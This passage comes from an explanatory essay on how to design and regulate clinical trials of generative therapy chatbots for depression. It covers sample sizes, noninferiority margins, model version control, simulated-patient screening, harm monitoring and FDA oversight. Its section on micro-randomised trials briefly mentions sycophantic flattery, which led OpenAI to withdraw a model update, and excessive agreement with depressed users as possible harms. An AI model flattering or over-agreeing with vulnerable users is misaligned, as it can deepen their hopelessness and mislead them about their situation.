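where *d*chatbot is the effect of the tested chatbot, *c* is the share of the control group using an assistant, and *d*own is the effect of that assistant. Take the estimates from Kuta and colleagues, 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT, and suppose that a third of the control group uses ChatGPT as much as the participants in that trial did. The observed effect is then 0.47 − 0.33 × 0.44, or about 0.32. A trial would need more than twice as many people to detect it.

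Excluding control participants who used ChatGPT would undo the balance that randomisation created, because people who turn to an assistant may be more distressed than those who don't. It would be better to keep everyone, ask both groups each week which chatbots they used and for what, and call the control "life as usual" rather than "no treatment".

When the control group can use free assistants, a trial estimates the benefit of offering the new chatbot to people who already have access to others. A health service would want to know this, but the estimate understates the effect of talking to a chatbot compared with talking to none. It also goes out of date because the free assistants keep changing.

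### How many people a trial needs

The standard error of the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, is √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of people in each group. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect *d* must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The 1.96 sets the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of crossing it. Solving for *n* gives

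*n* per arm = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

A trial needs about 163 people per group to detect *d* = 0.31, the average effect of mostly scripted chatbots on depression. To detect *d* = 0.10, an effect about a third as large, it needs 1,568 per group, nearly ten times as many.

Kuta and colleagues calculated a minimum sample of only 16 people per group, based on an effect of 1.24 from a trial of therapy delivered by humans. They describe the study as a pilot and say that detecting smaller effects was not a priority. That is reasonable, but the effect they assumed is four times the average for scripted chatbots.

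The figure of 1,568 matters most for noninferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. Researchers choose in advance the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. A margin of 0.10 standard deviations is half a point on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5. With that margin, a generative chatbot counts as noninferior to a scripted one if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes any loss larger than 0.10. If the two chatbots are equally effective, the margin replaces *d* in the sample size formula, so the trial needs 1,568 people per group, or 3,136 in total.

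The required number depends heavily on that assumption. If the generative chatbot is really 0.05 worse, the true difference is only 0.05 from the margin, and the trial needs 6,272 people per group. If it is 0.10 better, the trial needs only 392 per group.

A wider margin of 0.31 would save money because the trial would need only 163 people per group, but a generative chatbot with no effect could pass. A common approach starts from the low end of the confidence interval for the existing treatment's effect, here 0.17, and requires the new treatment to keep at least half of that. The margin would then be 0.085, slightly stricter than 0.10, and each group would need about 2,170 people.

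Poorly run trials tend to find noninferiority. If half the participants never open their assigned chatbot, the two groups will end up with similar scores however well the chatbots work. Contamination has the same effect. A noninferiority trial therefore needs a third group that gets neither chatbot, to show that the scripted one worked in that trial. Without this group, the generative chatbot could be found noninferior when neither chatbot had any effect.

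If the correlation between starting and final scores is 0.6, adjusting for starting scores cuts the required sample by 0.6², or 36%, to about 1,004 people per group. Allowing for 20% dropout raises this to 1,255. That is still far larger than any therapy chatbot trial so far, although trials of general-purpose assistants have recruited more than 2,000 people in total.

### Freezing, logging and replacing models

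The simplest way to deal with changing models is to use one fixed version throughout the trial. Researchers set the model, system prompt, guardrails, temperature and memory settings before the first participant joins and keep them the same until the last one finishes, so the trial tests a single version of the treatment. This is easier with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, because its developer can't update or retire the researchers' copy.

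The usual objection to testing a frozen model is that it is obsolete by the time the results appear. Kuta and colleagues tested GPT-4o from November 2024 to February 2025, but their paper came out in 2026, after OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5 and when few people choosing an assistant would choose GPT-4o.

This is a strong objection to applying the result to newer models without further evidence, but a weaker one to freezing the model, because a developer can keep offering the version it tested, much as a drug company keeps selling the same pill. But an older model may handle dangerous conversations worse than its successors, so a developer could have good reason to replace a version that has passed a trial.

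Researchers can instead allow updates and log them with Cloze, a platform from Flathers and colleagues that can also randomly assign participants to different models behind the same interface. But if everyone gets an update on the same day, differences in scores before and after the update may also reflect changes in the season, the news and the participants' own recovery. The timing of updates should therefore be randomized. In a stepped-wedge design, every group eventually switches to the new version, but at randomly assigned times, so researchers can compare people on the old and new versions during the same weeks.

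A bridging study tests whether evidence for one version can support the next. Drug companies run similar studies when they change how they make a medicine. For a chatbot, the study could have four steps:

1. Researchers give the old and new versions the same stored messages and simulated patients, and stop if the new version is clearly less safe.
2. They randomly assign users to one version or the other for a few weeks.
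3. They compare what the versions delivered, such as the share of users who completed a CBT exercise, against limits they set in advance.
4. If the new version falls outside the limits, it needs its own efficacy trial.

A bridging study can be much cheaper than a new noninferiority trial. Detecting a drop in exercise completion from 60% to 50% takes about 385 people per group. But the study's value depends on how strongly exercises are linked to recovery, and the evidence on mediators suggests that this link is modest. A bridging study can show that the new version still delivers the tested content, but it can't rule out that some other change in the chatbot's behaviour makes people worse.

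Repeated bridging can also gradually reduce a treatment's benefit. If each version is allowed to be up to 0.10 standard deviations worse than the last, three updates that all pass could remove almost all of an initial benefit of 0.31. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the one in the original trial, which is another reason to keep a frozen copy.

A platform trial keeps a common control group open while treatments enter and leave, so it can continue after the first comparison ends. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments this way. In a chatbot trial, a new model would be added as an arm once it had passed safety screening, and new participants could be randomly assigned to it. An arm would close if its model proved harmful or seemed unlikely to help, or once its question had been answered.

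Sharing a control group reduces the number of participants needed. Three separate trials with 163 people per group need 978 participants, while a platform trial with three chatbots and one control group needs 652. Each model should be compared only with controls who joined while its arm was open, because someone who joined the control group in 2024 had access to weaker free assistants than someone who joined in 2026.

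Testing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. If ten models have no effect and each has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help, the chance that at least one appears to help is about 22%, assuming the comparisons are independent. Researchers have to set stricter thresholds in advance, which raises the sample size again. A platform trial also can't shorten the time depression takes to change. If the main outcome is measured at three months and developers replace their models every few months, the results will still lag behind the models on the market, but by less than if researchers had to design, fund and recruit for a new trial each time.

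### Screening for harm before and after release

Simulated patients let researchers find some failures without exposing anyone to them. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) provide unusually direct evidence on how well a simulation predicts what happens with people. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to interview psychiatric patients, then compared it with the untrained version on 60 cases. In one test a language model played the patients, and in another psychiatrists did. The same automated grader scored both sets of conversations from 0 to 1.

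The trained version did better than the untrained one with both simulated patients and psychiatrists playing patients, so the simulation ranked the two versions correctly. But its advantage was 0.34 with simulated patients and 0.21 with psychiatrists. The researchers had trained the model in the same simulator, which may explain part of this gap. The simulated patients also seem to have been easier in general, since the untrained model scored higher with them too. The simulated interviews were much shorter, with the trained model taking a median of 16 turns, compared with 60 when psychiatrists played the patients.

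The results for individual cases are more worrying, because how much training helped on each case correlated at only 0.14 between the two tests (interval −0.12 to 0.40). A simulation might therefore correctly show that one model is better on average but reveal little about which patients it would help less. The evidence that simulations predict real users' recovery is weaker still, because psychiatrists played the patients and the task was diagnosis rather than therapy.

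Simulation is therefore much more useful for rejecting models than for approving them. In 256 simulated cases designed to provoke mistakes, the trained model failed to send 12.9% of patients to urgent care when they needed it, compared with 30.5% for the untrained model. Such a result gives a developer good reason to fix the model before a trial. Schmidgall and colleagues also point out that an output filter can't catch a model's failure to ask a necessary question, because there is no harmful text to block.

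In trials with real people, researchers need to define the harms before they see any results. These could include suicide attempts, emergency visits, new symptoms of mania or psychosis, a rise of at least 5 points on the PHQ-9, and neglect of friends or treatment because of the chatbot. Staff should ask every group the same questions on the same schedule. Otherwise, the chatbot group may report more harms only because its members have more contact with the study team.

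In comments to the FDA, the research institute Stanford HAI warns that hospitalisations and suicides are less objective outcomes than they appear. Whether someone goes to hospital can depend on the available beds or on a chatbot's advice to seek help, so a rise in admissions could mean that people got worse or that more of them got care. Independent clinicians who don't know which trial group a person was in could judge the cause of each event.

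Transcripts show what questionnaires miss, but a large trial produces too many to read in full. If reviewers read only the conversations that a classifier flags, they won't find the dangerous ones it missed. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 60 dangerous conversations out of 20,000, and reviewers find two more in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged ones. The classifier probably missed about 40 in total, so it caught only about 60% of the dangerous conversations. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, but it is more informative than a count of the alerts.

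Follow-up should continue after treatment ends. He et al. found almost no benefit for depression at 17 weeks or later, and dependence may only become obvious when people lose access. Six months of follow-up would show whether the benefit lasts and whether the people who relied most on the chatbot do badly without it.

### Changing one behaviour at a time

The designs so far compare whole products. A micro-randomised trial tests one feature many times in the same people. For example, each time a user reports a low mood, the software randomly assigns the chatbot to offer an exercise or keep listening, then asks about the user's mood the next morning. If 200 people each report a low mood ten times, the trial has 2,000 random assignments. Because each person gets both kinds of conversation, stable differences between people affect the comparison much less.

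This design can show when an exercise is worth offering, but not whether the chatbot treats depression. An exercise may feel unpleasant today and help next month, while flattery may feel good today and do harm later. A developer who optimised for next-day mood could produce the kind of sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a model update in April 2025. Conversations also affect later ones, since users remember what they learned and the model may store what they said. Longer gaps between assignments and a version without memory would reduce this problem, but would make the chatbot less like the real product.

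A dose-response trial assigns each person to one level of a chatbot behaviour for the whole study. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to vary friendliness in this way, and researchers could similarly vary agreement with the user or time spent on exercises. Testing several levels is more informative than testing two, because moderate warmth might help while both coldness and excessive warmth do harm, a pattern that a comparison of the extremes would miss.

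The results could also remain useful after the model is replaced. If trials of several models showed that more time on exercises reliably lowered users' depression, a developer could measure that time in a new version and better predict its effect. Nobody has shown that such relationships stay the same across models, so a platform trial should test them again as new arms enter.

It would be unethical to give depressed people a version that the team expects to reinforce their hopelessness. A trial could instead randomly assign participants to either the level of agreement found in a widely used assistant or a lower one. This would still test whether the usual level of agreement does harm.

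### What the FDA has asked for

The FDA regulates software according to its intended use. Software meant to treat a psychiatric condition is a medical device, while software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary*, 2025). At the November meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that wellness products such as Ash can stay low-risk under existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, replied in effect that the line between the categories is unreliable because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her point seems stronger for open-ended chatbots, whose users decide what to talk about.

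The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes the committee's advice on a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The committee wanted stronger controls than waitlists, few exclusion criteria, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, including how well people function. It also wanted to know how often a device misses a safety problem, and favoured testing in stages, beginning under a clinician's oversight. For autonomous devices, it asked for high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period. Almost no published trials of generative chatbots would meet all these requests.

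This was non-binding advice. The FDA's next major step was a discussion paper on generative devices of all kinds, published on 18 August 2026. It considers assessing devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two stages, with benchmark tests of knowledge and safety followed by clinical confirmation. The second stage could involve actors playing patients, a trial run in which the device's output doesn't affect care, or a study that follows real patients. For a therapy chatbot, only the last of these could show that depression improves.

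The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor a proposed change in policy. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app company's website, reports that the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices included no generative product for a mental health condition as of 29 September.

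The FDA already has a tool for products that change, called the predetermined change control plan. Before authorisation, a developer describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those updates without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020. A plan for a therapy chatbot could require a bridging study for each new model.

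This works less well if another company controls the model, as OpenAI does for products built on GPT. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to that company's updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. At the November meeting, Zuckerman called it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly. Therabot's Nicholas Jacobson thought developers should test their models continually while the FDA audits the process. That is more practical for a small agency, but it relies on companies to look hard for problems in their own products.

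Another question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. There may be no alternative for rare harms, since most trials can't detect them. But monitoring without a control group can't show whether a chatbot caused a user's decline. Companies could release updates to randomly chosen users first, which would provide a comparison at little extra cost.

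### Why Woebot closed

Woebot was tested in more trials than most chatbots but never became an authorised treatment. In 2021 the FDA gave its program for postpartum depression a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but is not an authorisation. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported in April that the company would retire its app on 30 June.

The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that this was a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also given no guidance on how to test products built on large language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would avoid FDA regulation.

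This is the founder's own account, and a company may have other commercial reasons to close an app. Still, it illustrates a problem with every design described here. A developer who claims that a chatbot treats depression may have to pay for large trials, while one who sells a similar chatbot for "wellness" may not. Public funders could pay for a shared platform trial, which would lower the cost for each company and put independent researchers in charge.

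### One trial that combines these designs

Suppose a publicly funded team with no stake in any product wants to know whether a generative CBT chatbot works at least as well as a scripted one. It recruits adults with PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more, including people with suicidal thoughts unless they are in immediate danger. The team hosts an open-weight model and records every setting.

The team starts with simulated patients and then with clinicians playing patients, and fixes any dangerous failures. Next, 200 people use the chatbot for four weeks while staff read every message. A micro-randomised comparison in this group helps decide when the chatbot should offer exercises. The team then freezes the program and randomly assigns new participants to four groups for eight weeks:

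| Group | People | What a comparison with the generative CBT chatbot shows |
|---|---|---|
| Generative CBT chatbot | 1,260 | — |
| Scripted chatbot with the same exercises | 1,260 | whether the generative chatbot is noninferior |
| Same model, told only to listen | 400 | whether the exercises add anything |
| Life as usual, with other chatbot use recorded | 400 | whether the chatbot improves on what people do now |

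The two large groups are big enough for a margin of 0.10, assuming equal effects, 20% dropout and a correlation of 0.6 between starting and final scores. On the same assumptions, comparisons with the smaller groups could detect a difference of about 0.14. The main outcome is the PHQ-9 score at eight weeks. Interviewers who don't know the group assignments assess a random subset of participants, and all participants answer questions about daily functioning and the prespecified harms until six months after treatment.

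All arms have access to emergency help. Staff review flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest, and an independent board can stop any arm. If a better model appears during the trial, it is added as a new arm after the same screening, with its own concurrent controls. The frozen version stays available for bridging studies.

If the generative CBT chatbot is noninferior to the scripted one and both beat life as usual, the team has direct evidence that the benefit of this script carried over to this model. If the listening version does just as well, the exercises probably didn't cause the benefit. If the scripted chatbot fails to beat life as usual, noninferiority to it would be little evidence that the generative chatbot works.

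With 3,320 people in its main phase, the trial would be expensive but still too small to detect the rarest harms. Even if none of the 1,260 people given the generative CBT chatbot suffered a particular harm, its true rate could be as high as about 1 in 420, by the rule of three. Checking for rarer harms would require monitoring after the chatbot's release, with the same definitions of harm and ideally the same random assignment.
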